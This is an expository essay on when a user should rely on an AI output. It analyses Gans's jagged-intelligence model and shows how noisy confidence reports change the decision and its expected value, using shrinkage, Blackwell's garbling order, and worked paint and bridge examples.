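# Noisy confidence reports and the decision to rely on an AI output

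## Deciding whether to use an AI output, with and without knowing its error

People who use AI systems decide for each task whether to rely on an output or manage without it. The decision would be easy if every output came with its true error, because users could keep the good outputs and decline the bad ones. Real systems provide weaker information, such as a stated confidence that follows the true error only loosely. The value of this information to a user who handles it well lies between the value of seeing the error exactly and the value of seeing nothing of it. The University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans (2026) solved these two simpler cases in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*.

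The problem exists because the error varies so much from task to task. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined the phrase "jagged intelligence" for this in 2024. In *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, Metz (2026) describes how Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk, even though AI systems had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad a few months earlier.

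In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose measuring the unevenness by expressing an AI system's score on each test in standard deviations above or below the human average. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 1.99 above the average of human experts on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below the human average on a set of visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47, so it was both better and more even. These two tests are only an illustration, and users can tell a mathematics problem from a visual puzzle. Unevenness is more of a problem when two tasks look alike but the system's error differs between them. Experience helps, but by the time users know well where a system fails, the system has changed. Metz reports that many of the weaknesses people pointed out in 2024 and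 early 2025 had gone by April 2026.

### What an output is worth

Someone who wants to know how many litres of paint a room needs can ask an AI, or measure the walls and calculate the amount by hand. Suppose that an exactly right answer from the AI is worth 20 euros more than the calculation by hand, because it saves time, and that an error reduces this benefit by 5 euros times the square of the error in litres. An error of one litre then reduces it by 5 euros, two litres by 20 euros and three litres by 45 euros. The AI is worth using as long as the expected squared error is below 4.

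Three quantities describe the situation. The local error, V, is the expected squared error of the output on this particular task. The error tolerance, q, is the local error at which using the output is worth exactly as much as not using it, here 4. The outside option is whatever the user does without the AI, and its payoff serves as the zero point. If an error-free output counts as 1, then using the AI pays

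1 − V/q.

For the paint, a local error of 1 gives 0.75, or 15 of the 20 euros. A local error of 9 gives −1.25, a loss of 25 euros compared with measuring by hand. If the shop mixes the paint to order and will not take it back, a miss might cost four times as much, and q falls to 1. More generally, if a right answer is worth B, the outside option is worth B₀, and each unit of squared error costs c, then q = (B − B₀)/c. The tolerance q is therefore lower when mistakes cost more or when the alternative is better.

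V is the expected error, so even when a user knows V, the actual error of a particular output may be larger or smaller. The same formula covers questions with only right and wrong answers, such as whether to walk or drive to the garage. If a wrong answer counts as an error of 1, V is the probability that the answer is wrong, and q is the highest probability of a mistake that the user can accept.

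Gans took this payoff from *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2024). That paper models scientific research, with a decision-maker who chooses, for every question, between acting on existing knowledge and taking an outside option. Carnehl and Schneider derive the payoff by assuming that she tries to match the truth and that her loss grows with the square of her distance from it. In the extremes they consider, she acts only on what is certain as q approaches zero, and on any conjecture, however vague, as q grows without limit. Learning the error of a particular conjecture would help her little at either extreme, because her choice is almost always the same, but it matters for values of q in between.

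### Where the error comes from in Gans's model

How often a user encounters a large error depends on the distribution of V across tasks, which Gans derives from a simple model of what an AI has learned.

All tasks lie on a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task has one correct answer, which is a number. The correct answers follow a Brownian motion along the line, which is a continuous but very jittery random path. The variance of the difference between two tasks' answers equals the distance between the tasks. Neighbouring tasks therefore tend to have similar answers, though the answer can change noticeably even over a short distance.

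The AI has the right answer at certain points on the line. Gans scatters these known points at random with density λ, so the average gap between neighbours is 1/λ. The density stands for anything that makes a system reliable in some neighbourhood of tasks, such as training data or documents it can look up. Random scattering produces many short gaps and a few long ones. The user does not see where the points are.

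For a task between two known points, the AI interpolates: it takes the straight line between the two known answers and reads off the value at the task. No other estimate from the same points has a smaller expected squared error. If the gap has length X and the task lies at distance s from one end, the error that remains is

V = s(X − s)/X.

This is zero at both ends of the gap and largest in the middle, where it reaches X/4. Its average over the gap is X/6. Long gaps are therefore bad in the middle and on average, but tasks at their very edges are as safe as any.

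A random task is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one because long gaps take up more of the line. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. For the same reason, someone who gets to a bus stop at a random moment will usually have arrived during one of the longer intervals between buses. In Gans's model, gap lengths have the density λe^(−λX). The chance that a task falls in a particular gap is proportional to the gap's length, so the gap around a random task has the density λ²Xe^(−λX) and a mean of 2/λ, twice the average gap. Half of all tasks fall in gaps more than 1.68 times the average length, which make up about 19% of all gaps.

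The mean local error, μ, follows at once. The average error in a gap is a sixth of its length, and the gap around a random task has an average length of 2/λ, so

μ = (1/6) × (2/λ) = 1/(3λ).

A test with one question from each gap would put the mean at 1/(6λ), half the true figure for users. This difference comes from how the test samples questions, and a similar one arises in practice. In a second paper, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) argues that an organisation loses more in deployment than a benchmark suggests exactly when the tasks it uses most are those the system handles worst.

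One number now summarises the user's position. It is the ratio of the tolerance to the mean error,

R = q/μ = 3λq.

The user can tolerate twice the average error at R = 2 and half of it at R = 0.5. Gans needs only R because increasing the density of known points shrinks all gaps in the same proportion. The errors get smaller, but their standard deviation stays at 0.89 times their mean. Doubling the density therefore has the same effect on the user's payoff as doubling the tolerance.

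### Using the AI without any information

A user who knows nothing about the task at hand can only adopt a policy for all tasks together. A firm that makes an AI tool the default for its staff is in this position, and so is anyone who decides on a subscription. The average payoff from using the AI on every task, which is blind adoption, is

1 − μ/q = 1 − 1/R.

Blind adoption has a payoff of 1 − 1/R per task, which is positive only if R exceeds 1. At R = 2 the payoff is 0.5. At R = 0.5 it would be −1, so a sensible user doesn't use the AI and takes the outside option, which has a payoff of 0. The best blind choice therefore has a payoff of 0 or 1 − 1/R, whichever is larger.

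Only the mean error matters to a user who doesn't know the error of each output. Two systems with the same mean are equally good for this user, even if one is mediocre on every task and the other is excellent on most tasks and very poor on a few.

### Using the AI with the error in view

If the user sees the error V before deciding, the best rule is to use the output when V is at most q and take the outside option otherwise. This is calibrated deferral in Gans's sense of "calibrated", which is stricter than the usual statistical sense because the user learns the true error of each individual output. The payoff on a task is the larger of 1 − V/q and 0, and the value of the policy is the mean payoff over all tasks.

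An AI always has positive value to a user who knows its error on each task, even if it is far too unreliable to adopt blindly. However low the user's tolerance for error, some tasks lie close enough to a known point that the error falls below that tolerance, and the user can accept the AI's output on those tasks and decline the rest.

Gans calls the difference between calibrated deferral and blind adoption the cost of blindness. It equals the mean of V − q over the tasks where V exceeds q, counted as zero elsewhere and divided by q. In other words, it adds up the losses that a blind adopter takes on bad tasks and a calibrated user avoids. For his model he obtains a closed form,

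Δ(R) = (2/9) e^(−2R/3) [R K₀(2R/3) + (3 − R) K₁(2R/3)],

where K₀ and K₁ are modified Bessel functions, standard functions that fall towards zero as their argument grows.

This loss can overstate the benefit of seeing the error. At R = 0.5 it is 1.18, more than an error-free output is worth, but a user with no information would not adopt the AI at that R and so would not incur the loss. The fair comparison is with the best blind choice, and seeing the error improves on that by only 0.18. The table gives the payoffs per task for several values of R, calculated from the formulas in Gans.

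| R | Blind adoption | Best blind choice | Calibrated deferral | Gain over best blind choice | Share of tasks on which the calibrated user relies on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −3.00 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 18% |
| 0.5 | −1.00 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 35% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 88% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 96% |

The gain from knowing the error peaks at R = 1, where the blind user is indifferent between using the AI and not using it. Below R = 1, the blind user does not use the AI, and knowing the error helps by identifying good outputs that would have gone unused. These become rarer as R falls. Above R = 1, the blind user uses the AI, and knowing the error helps the user avoid bad outputs, which become rarer and less harmful as R rises. At R = 1, the gains on good tasks and the losses on bad ones cancel exactly, at 0.34 each,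 so the blind user forgoes 0.34 per task under either policy.

The decline is much steeper on the upper side because knowing the error changes fewer decisions there. A user at R = 2 goes from always using the AI to using it on 88% of tasks, since only the remaining 12% have errors above the tolerance. A user at R = 0.5 goes from never using the AI to using it on 35% of tasks. As the table shows, knowing the error can either increase or reduce use, and both users are better off for it.

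Even if the known points were evenly spaced, a user would gain from knowing the error of each output, because the error would still vary between the ends of a gap and its middle. Repeating the calculation for evenly spaced points gives a gain of 0.19 at R = 1, a little more than half of the figure with random gaps.

### A bridge with two spans

A small example from Gans shows the arithmetic, which is hard to see in the Bessel functions. He pictures the known points as the pylons of a bridge and the AI's estimates as planks between them, which sag more over longer spans. The bridge alternates between 2-metre and 8-metre spans, and the user accepts spans of up to 6 metres.

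An inspector who averages over spans gets 5 metres, which is within the limit, and approves the bridge. But a walker covers 20% of the distance on 2-metre spans and 80% on 8-metre spans. Averaged over the distance walked, the span length is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres, which is over the limit.

The average error on a span is a sixth of its length, so short spans have V = 1/3 and long ones V = 4/3. The 6-metre rule corresponds to q = 1. A task on a short span then has a payoff of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and a task on a long one has a payoff of 1 − 4/3 = −1/3.

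| | Short spans | Long spans |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | 20% | 80% |
| Local error V | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| Payoff from using the AI (q = 1) | 2/3 | −1/3 |

Using the AI on every task without knowing its error gives an average payoff of 0.2 × 2/3 − 0.8 × 1/3 = −0.133 per task, so a user without that knowledge does best by not using the AI, for a payoff of 0. A user who can tell low-error tasks from high-error ones uses the AI only on the low-error tasks and gets an average of 0.2 × 2/3 = 0.133. All of this gain comes from the information, since the user would otherwise have rejected the system. The mean error is 1.133, so R is about 0.88, not far below the point where information is most valuable.

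The example treats every step on a span as equally risky by giving each span its average error. In the full model the error varies along the span, and Gans shows that the ends of a long span are always safe. With q = 1, the first and last 1.17 metres of each 8-metre span have an error below the tolerance. A user who could see the error at every step would use those stretches as well and earn 0.244 per task instead of 0.133. The simpler version describes a user who knows only which kind of span a task is on. It understates what perfect information could achieve, but it is much easier to work with because only two errors can occur.

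### What the model idealises

Real tasks differ in many ways, but a line has only one dimension. Gans shows that the inspection paradox also holds in more dimensions, where gaps become regions around the known points and a random task still tends to fall in a large region. The exact doubling of the mean error may not hold, because the link between a region's size and the error inside it depends on how answers are correlated. The density of real coverage, λ, also varies from place to place, so some areas stay hard even for a large system, and a user may well know which ones.

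The model also assumes that the AI makes the best possible use of the known points, so its error comes only from the uncertainty they leave. Actual systems can do worse than their training data would allow, and they can be wrong about things the data contain. This changes the size and distribution of V, which would shift the figures of 0.18, 0.34 and 0.05. The decision rule and the comparison of the two policies still hold, because both work for any distribution of V. The two-span bridge example, for instance, does not need Brownian motion once the two errors are given.

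The assumption that the user knows the stakes is more open to question. In the model, q is fixed across tasks and losses rise in proportion to V. A lawyer or a doctor might reasonably object that one very large error can do more damage than many moderate ones of the same total size. Gans extends the model to address this by subtracting a further penalty of φ(V/q)² from the payoff, where φ sets the weight on large errors. The value of blind adoption then depends on the spread of errors as well as their mean. With φ = 1, the AI has to reach R = 1.93 before blind adoption breaks even, almost twice the reliability that the basic model requires.

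Finally, the calibrated user sees V exactly and for free, which Gans calls a deliberately stark benchmark. He suggests replacing it with a signal equal to the true error plus random noise. He notes that the user returns to calibrated deferral as the noise vanishes and is blind again when unlimited noise makes the signal useless, but he does not work out the cases in between.

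## How to act on a noisy report of the error

Gans sketches the noisy case in a few lines. The user sees a report

S = V + noise,

where the noise might be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. The user then relies on the output when E[V | S], the expected error given the report, is at most q. Standard results on noisy signals are enough to derive this rule and its limits at no noise and at unlimited noise, and to settle whether more noise can ever help.

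### Why the expected error counts

Using an output yields 1 − V/q, so a user who sees only the report S expects 1 − E[V | S]/q, where E[V | S] is the average local error over all tasks that produce this report. The outside option yields 0, so the output is worth using when E[V | S] is at most q. No other rule based on S does better on average, because this one picks the better action for every value of S.

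The expected error can differ a lot from the reported error. On the two-span bridge, 20% of tasks fall on short spans, with an error of 1/3, and 80% on long spans, with an error of 4/3. The tolerance is 1. Suppose an indicator shows the right type of span 60% of the time, on short and long spans alike. It shows "short" correctly on 12% of all tasks and wrongly on 32%, so nearly three quarters of the tasks marked "short" are on long spans. The expected error after "short" is 1.06, which exceeds the tolerance, so the user should decline. If the indicator is right 75% of the time, the expected error after "short" is 0.90, and the user should accept.

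### Reports and the pull towards the average

If both the local error and the noise are normal, the expected error has a simple formula, which Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, presents as the basic case of learning from a noisy signal:

E[V | S] = μ + r(S − μ), with r = ω²/(ω² + τ²).

The signal share r is the fraction of the variance in reports that comes from real differences between tasks. With r = 0.5, a report 4 units above the average raises the expected error by only 2 units. Statisticians use the term "shrinkage" for this pull towards the average.

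Shrinkage is necessary because a very high report can come either from a task with a very high error or from a task with a more ordinary error and noise that pushes the report up. Ordinary tasks are more common than extreme ones, so part of the excess is usually noise. Likewise, part of the shortfall in a very low report is usually noise. The weight r is the covariance of V and S divided by the variance of S. The covariance is ω² when the noise is unrelated to the error.

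After seeing the report, the user still does not know V exactly. In the normal case, the remaining variance is (1 − r)ω² whatever the report. This uncertainty doesn't affect the decision, because the payoff falls linearly with V and so only the average of V matters. It would matter under the extra penalty φ(V/q)² that Gans considers for large errors, because the average of V² exceeds the square of the average by the remaining variance. With q = 4, φ = 1 and ω = 1.5, a user who knows the error should accept one of up to 2.47, but a user who has only a report with r = 0.5 should accept an expected error of at most 2.34.

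### The cutoff on the report

It is often more convenient to have a rule for the report itself. Setting the expected error equal to q and solving for S gives the highest report at which the user should still rely on the AI:

μ + (q − μ)/r.

The same cutoff can be written as q + (τ²/ω²)(q − μ), where the second term is its difference from the tolerance q. Without noise, the cutoff equals q, as in calibrated deferral. Noise raises the cutoff if q is above the mean error μ and lowers it if q is below μ.

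In the paint example, the tolerance is 4 if the shop takes back unused paint and 1 if it mixes the paint to order. Suppose the AI's local error has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Blind adoption is then worthwhile only in the first case. For each user, the table gives the cutoff and the share of tasks on which they rely on the AI.

| Signal share r | Noise level τ | Cutoff, q = 4 | Tasks used, q = 4 | Cutoff, q = 1 | Tasks used, q = 1 |
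|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 84% | 1 | 16% |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 4.38 | 87% | 0.63 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 92% | −0.5 | 8% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 10 | 99% | −5 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 17.5 | 99.9% | −12.5 | 0.1% |

At r = 0.5, a report of 5 is above the first user's tolerance, but the expected error is 3.75 and the output is worth using. A report of 0.5 is below the second user's tolerance, yet the expected error is 1.5 and the user should calculate by hand. Noise thus makes the first user more lenient and the second stricter. Both move towards what they would do without any report. (The negative cutoffs are possible because noise can push a report below zero even when the error is positive.)

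As noise grows, r falls towards zero and the cutoff moves towards plus or minus infinity. The reports also spread out, but more slowly, because their standard deviation grows in proportion to 1/√r while the cutoff's distance from the mean grows in proportion to 1/r. In the limit, the first user therefore accepts every output and the second accepts none. If q equals μ, the cutoff stays at μ and the user accepts half of all outputs at any noise level, though when reports are very noisy the accepted half is hardly better than the rejected half.

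### What unlimited noise leads to

Gans writes that the rule becomes blind adoption as the noise grows without limit. This is right only if R, the ratio of the tolerance to the mean error μ, is at least 1. If R is below 1, the expected error for every task approaches μ, which is above the tolerance, so the user declines everything. The payoff therefore approaches that of the best blind choice. Gans uses this value for the blind user elsewhere in the paper, so only the wording is wrong.

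The best blind choice is therefore also the right baseline for the value of a noisy report. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) likewise measures the value of information against the best fixed action, the one a rational user would take without seeing any signal.

### Why more noise never helps

At its best use, a report with a noise level of 0.75 gives at least as high an average payoff as one with a noise level of 1.5 on the same tasks. The user could add independent normal noise to the better report so that it has exactly the same statistical relation to the true error as the worse one. Variances of independent noise add up, so the extra noise needs a standard deviation of √(1.5² − 0.75²), or about 1.30. The user could then follow the best rule for the worse report and get the same average payoff.

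A signal that someone can produce by adding noise to another signal, without looking at the truth again, is a garbling of it. The statistician David Blackwell proved in 1951 and 1953 that garbling is the general test of whether one signal is better than another. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, gives the theorem as three equivalent conditions:

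- The second signal is a garbling of the first.
- Every strategy that is achievable with the second signal is also achievable with the first.
- Every rational decision-maker, whatever their prior beliefs and their losses, does at least as well with the first signal as with the second.

For normal noise, the first condition holds whenever the second report has the higher τ, and the third then applies to every tolerance q and every distribution of errors. The two reports don't have to come from the same source because, as Liang points out, garbling concerns only how each signal relates to the truth. Even if two confidence tools make unrelated mistakes, a user who can have only one should choose the one with less normal noise.

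The same order includes the limiting cases of no noise and no information. Every noisy report is a garbling of the true error, and a constant is a garbling of every report. Welfare with a noisy report therefore lies between the payoff of the best blind choice and that of calibrated deferral, and it never rises as τ grows, though the order does not determine how fast it falls.

A second proof explains the loss. If m is the expected error after a report, the user's payoff is the larger of 1 − m/q and 0. As m rises, the payoff falls in a straight line until m reaches q, then stays at 0. This function is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Extra noise blends reports together and replaces their expected errors with an average. By Jensen's inequality, the payoff at that average is never higher than the average of the original payoffs.

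If q = 4 and two equally common reports indicate expected errors of 3 and 7, the user accepts the first for a payoff of 0.25 and declines the second, for an average of 0.125 per task. If noise makes the two reports indistinguishable, the expected error is 5, so the user declines both and gets 0. Blending equally common reports with expected errors of 1 and 3 doesn't change the payoff, because the user accepts both either way and gets 0.5 on average. Noise therefore lowers the payoff only when it mixes tasks from both sides of the tolerance. Normal noise always mixes some of them, so welfare falls strictly as τ rises.

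### When errors are not normal

Local error can't be negative, but a normal distribution has no lower bound, and in the paint example it gives about 5% of tasks a negative error. In Gans's model, the errors start at zero and have a long tail of high values, with 61% of tasks below the mean. The formula for the expected error doesn't hold for that distribution, but the proof that noise never helps still does, since it relies only on the noise being normal.

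With normal noise, the expected error rises in a straight line with the report only if the errors themselves are normal, as *L¹ Estimation* (2023) proves in four ways. One of the proofs uses Tweedie's formula, which for noise of standard deviation τ is

E[V | S] = S + τ² × (slope of the logarithm of the density of reports at S).

The table applies the rule to Gans's distribution with as much noise as real variation, so that r = 0.5. All values are multiples of the mean error.

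| Report | Expected error by the straight-line formula | Expected error in Gans's model |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.14 |

Low reports carry little information in this model, because errors can't fall below zero and most of the differences among low reports are noise. High reports deserve more weight than the straight-line estimate gives them, because the long tail makes very large errors fairly common. A user whose tolerance equals the mean error should accept outputs with reported errors up to about 1.4, compared with a straight-line cutoff of 1.

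The middle row also shows that a report of exactly the average error should lead the user to expect less than the average, because so many tasks have low errors. "Pulled towards the average" is therefore not quite accurate here. *Imprecision Attenuates Updating* (Vaeth 2025) shows that the expected error always lies between the report and the average when the errors and the noise both have symmetric distributions with a single peak. If the errors are also log-concave, a condition that rules out heavy tails, then reducing log-concave noise without changing its shape always moves the expected error closer to the report. Gans's errors are not symmetric, so neither result is guaranteed for them.

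A single cutoff still exists when the noise is normal, because a higher report then always means a higher expected error, whatever the distribution of V. *A General Derivative Identity for the Conditional Expectation* (2021) relates the slope of the expected value to the uncertainty that remains. For normal noise, the slope at a given report is the remaining variance of V divided by τ², which is positive whenever any uncertainty remains.

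### When the noise has another shape

Other kinds of noise can break this link between higher reports and higher errors. Liang describes an example by Lagziel and Lehrer in which an editor relies on referees who grade papers correctly 80% of the time and are otherwise two grades too high or too low. The best papers are rare, so weaker papers receive many of the top grades. If the editor publishes only the top-rated 5%, the average quality of the published papers is close to B+. Publishing the top-rated 13% raises the average to A−.

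Comparing two reports is also harder when the noise has a different shape. Suppose that tasks have errors of 0, 2 and 4, equally often. Report A is always off by 1, equally often too high and too low. Report B is exact on 90% of tasks and off by 4 on the rest, again in either direction. The standard deviation of the noise is 1 for A and 1.26 for B. If the user always acts on the expected error, the payoffs per task are as follows.

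| Tolerance | Report A | Report B | True error known |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| q = 2 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

Report A often leaves open whether the error is 0 or 2. This is a serious problem at a tolerance of 1 but harmless at a tolerance of 2, where an output with an error of 2 is worth exactly as much as the outside option. Report B occasionally confuses 0 with 4, which hurts both users. Neither report is better for everyone, and the one with the larger τ is better at q = 1. Report B also has no sensible cutoff, because a user with q = 1 should accept at 0 but decline at the lower value of −2. A value of 0 almost always means an error of 0, while −2 can only come from an error of 2.

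Blackwell's condition is very demanding for reports with additive noise. Vaeth cites Boll's 1955 result that one such report dominates another only if the second's noise is the first's plus further independent noise. For example, a report with noise spread evenly between −1 and 1 dominates one with noise spread evenly between −c and c only if c is a whole number, so neither dominates the other when c = 1.5.

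That failure matters less for this user because Blackwell's order has to hold for all possible decisions. A weaker order, due to Lehmann, covers only monotone decisions, which *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) describes as those where higher actions become more valuable in higher states. The choice here is monotone, since relying on the AI gets steadily less attractive as the error rises. Under Lehmann's order, scaling down noise of a given shape is always an improvement if the shape is log-concave, as normal, logistic, Laplace and flat noise are. The user should therefore prefer noise between −1 and 1 to noise between −1.5 and 1.5 at every q. However, τ alone can't rank reports whose noise differs in shape.

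### What the user has to know

To calculate the cutoff, a user needs to know the mean error μ, its standard deviation ω and the noise level τ, as well as the tolerance. Guo and colleagues explicitly make a corresponding assumption, that their rational decision-maker knows how often each state occurs and how signals arise in each state. Few users of an AI system have this knowledge.

The user can learn part of the distribution of errors from the reports themselves. If the noise averages out to zero, the mean of many reports is μ and their variance is ω² + τ². The user can't tell from this sum how much of the variance is noise, so they also need either an independent estimate of τ or a record of outcomes. If the noise is normal and τ is known, Tweedie's formula gives the expected error for each report from the distribution of reports, without any assumption about how errors vary. Statisticians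 call such methods empirical Bayes.

A record of outcomes is simpler to use than a formula for shrinkage. Someone who often buys paint can write down each report and, once the room is finished, how many litres the AI was wrong by. The average squared error among past tasks with similar reports is a direct estimate of E[V | S]. The record needs enough tasks at each level of the report, and a new version of the AI can make it useless.

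A user who puts inaccurate numbers into the correction will get the wrong cutoff. If r is 0.5, a user with q = 4 who believes it is 0.8 will reject outputs with reported errors above 4.38. This rules out outputs with expected errors between 3.44 and 4, which are worth using. With q = 1, the same mistake leads the user to accept outputs with expected errors of up to 1.56. Skipping the correction is equivalent to assuming that r is 1.

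Whether a report can do harm depends on how people use it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) note in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* that a signal never has negative value if it is used optimally, because the decision-maker can always ignore it. But in their model, people treat an AI's advice as independent of what they already know, even when both rest on the same evidence. An informative signal can then leave them worse off than no signal.

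## How expected welfare falls as the noise grows

As the noise grows, expected welfare falls from the payoff of calibrated deferral to that of the best choice made without a report. How quickly it falls depends mainly on how strongly the user would favor one option without a report. A user who would be nearly indifferent can still benefit substantially from a very noisy report, while a user with a clear default loses most of the benefit once the noise is moderate. When errors and noise are both normally distributed, one short formula covers all these cases.

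### The gain in the normal case

After a report S, the user expects an error of m = μ + r(S − μ). The payoff is 1 − m/q if m is at most q, and 0 otherwise, so average welfare depends on how m varies across tasks. Reports have a variance of ω² + τ², so m has a variance of r²(ω² + τ²) = rω². The expected error m is therefore normal with mean μ and standard deviation ρω, where ρ = √r is the correlation between reports and true errors. As ρ falls from 1 to 0, m goes from varying as much as the true error does to equaling μ on every task.

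What remains is to average the positive part of a normal variable. Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023), in *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions*, give the standard formula for this, which they trace to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in the 1960s. Health economists use it to calculate what better evidence about a treatment would be worth. Applying it to 1 − m/q and subtracting the payoff of the best blind choice gives the gain from the report:

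gain = (ω/q) · ρ · L(d/ρ), with d = |μ − q|/ω and L(z) = φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z)).

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(z) is the probability of a value below z.

The factor ω/q is the spread of errors relative to the tolerance. If all tasks had the same error, ω would be zero and a report could not separate better outputs from worse ones. The factor ρ reduces this spread to the part that the report reveals. The distance d is the gap between the average task and the point of indifference, in standard deviations of the error, so it measures how clear-cut the blind choice is. L(z) is the average amount by which a standard normal variable exceeds z, counting zero whenever it falls short. It drops quickly, from 0.399 at z = 0 to 0.083 at z = 1 and 0.0085 at z = 2. The formula uses L(d/ρ) because noise makes expected errors vary less, so it takes a more unusual report to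 change the decision.

The formula is the same whether the default is to use the AI or decline it. In the paint example, with a mean error of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the users with tolerances of 4 and 1 have opposite defaults but the same d. The table adds a third user with a tolerance of 2.5. An error-free output is worth 20 euros to all three.

| Tolerance q | Best blind choice | d | Gain if the error is known | Gain at r = 0.5 |
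|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Use the AI, €7.50 | 1 | €0.62 | €0.19 |
| 2.5 | Indifferent, €0 | 0 | €4.79 | €3.39 |
| 1 | Calculate by hand, €0 | 1 | €2.50 | €0.75 |

The strict user gains four times as much as the lenient one because each unit of squared error costs 20 euros instead of 5. Both keep the same share of the full gain at r = 0.5, about 30%, while the indifferent user keeps 71%.

### How much of the gain survives

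The share of the full gain that a noisy report preserves depends only on ρ and d, because the factor ω/q cancels. The first row of the next table gives the full gain in units of ω/q, and the other rows give this share.

| Correlation ρ | Signal share r | Noise τ as a multiple of ω | d = 0 | d = 0.5 | d = 1 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.399 | 0.198 | 0.083 | 0.008 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 90% | 82% | 73% | 49% |
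| 0.71 | 0.5 | 1 | 71% | 50% | 30% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.73 | 50% | 21% | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 3.18 | 30% | 3% | 0.04% | practically 0 |

An indifferent user keeps a share ρ of the gain. The share is smaller for everyone else, and it falls further as the default gets firmer. With a correlation of 0.5, half of the gain survives at d = 0 but only a twentieth at d = 1. A report that is good enough for an indifferent user may therefore be nearly useless to a colleague with much higher or lower stakes, even on the same tasks.

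Users with clear defaults lose a larger share of their benefit, but that benefit was small to begin with. In absolute terms, the indifferent user loses the most from noise, because a slight increase in ρ raises the gain by (ω/q)φ(d/ρ) per unit of ρ, which is largest at d = 0. At r = 0.5, the loss in units of ω/q is 0.117 for d = 0 and 0.058 for d = 1.

Exact indifference is rare, but the results for it are a good guide to users who are nearly indifferent. At d = 0.1, a report with a correlation of 0.5 preserves 44% of the gain, compared with 50% at exact indifference. The relative difference becomes large only when the report is very poor. At a correlation of 0.1, the user at d = 0.1 keeps about 2% of the gain, while the indifferent user keeps 10%.

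### When the noise is small

A small amount of noise costs very little, and the cost grows with the square of τ. The noise changes a decision only if the true error is close enough to the tolerance for the report to land on the wrong side. The share of tasks in this narrow band is proportional to τ. On those tasks V is close to q, so using the AI and declining it pay almost the same, and the average loss from a wrong decision is also proportional to τ. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about

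f(q) · τ²/(2q),

where f(q) is the density of tasks whose error equals the tolerance. This approximation doesn't require normal errors. It works for any distribution with a smooth density around q.

In the paint example, the users with tolerances of 4 and 1 lose about 1.4% of their gain when the noise is 0.15. Doubling the noise to 0.3 raises the loss to 5.6%, almost exactly four times as much. Perfecting a report that is already very accurate therefore helps these users little.

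The square law holds only while the noise is small compared with the spread of errors. At τ = 0.75, half the standard deviation of the errors, both users lose 29% of the gain, and at τ = 1.5 they lose 70%.

### When the noise is large

When the noise is large, the user discounts the report so heavily that only an extreme value overturns the default. This happens on a share 1 − Φ(d/ρ) of tasks. For d = 1, that share falls from 16% without noise to about one in 1,300 at r = 0.1. When the decision changes, the expected error is usually only just past the tolerance, so the change adds little welfare. At r = 0.1, the expected gain is 0.08% of the gain without noise.

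The gain falls more slowly for an indifferent user (d = 0). The cutoff stays at the mean, so the user's choice depends on the report in every task, however noisy the report is. The gain is then proportional to ρ, which is close to ω/τ at high noise, so doubling the noise roughly halves the gain. When the user has a clear default, the gain shrinks faster than any power of ρ and soon becomes negligible.

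### The bridge with an unreliable indicator

On the two-span bridge, 20% of tasks fall on short spans and pay 2/3 if the user relies on the AI, while 80% fall on long spans and pay −1/3. Suppose an indicator names the right type of span on a share a of tasks, at least half of the time and equally often for both types. A user who relies on the AI whenever the indicator shows "short" earns

0.2 · a · 2/3 − 0.8 · (1 − a) · 1/3 = 0.4a − 0.267.

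Following the indicator gives the user an expected welfare of 0.4a − 0.267. If this is negative, the user does better to ignore the indicator and decline every task, which gives an expected welfare of 0.

| Share of correct indications a | Welfare per task | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2/3 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.75 | 0.033 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.053 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.093 | 70% |
| 1 | 0.133 | 100% |

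An indicator that is right 65% of the time is informative but has no value to this user, because the expected error exceeds the tolerance even when it shows "short". Above two thirds, each percentage point of accuracy adds 0.004 to expected welfare. One third of that gain comes from recognising more short spans and two thirds from wrongly accepting fewer long ones.

This curve differs at both ends from the curve for normally distributed noise. At the lower end, welfare is exactly zero over a range of noise levels because the indicator has only two readings and neither justifies a change. A report with normal noise occasionally takes a value extreme enough to justify one. If the user saw the span's average error plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the difference between the two errors, expected welfare under the best rule would still be 0.025 per task. With a standard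 deviation of 2, it would be 0.003.

A fall in accuracy from 100% to 99% already reduces the gain by 3%, because no task is close enough to the tolerance for a wrong decision to be nearly harmless. For the same reason, normal noise of 0.1 would barely reduce the gain, since it would take an error of about five standard deviations to confuse a short span with a long one. Many small errors can therefore leave every decision unchanged, while large errors lead to harmful decisions even when they are rare.

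### The value of small amounts of information

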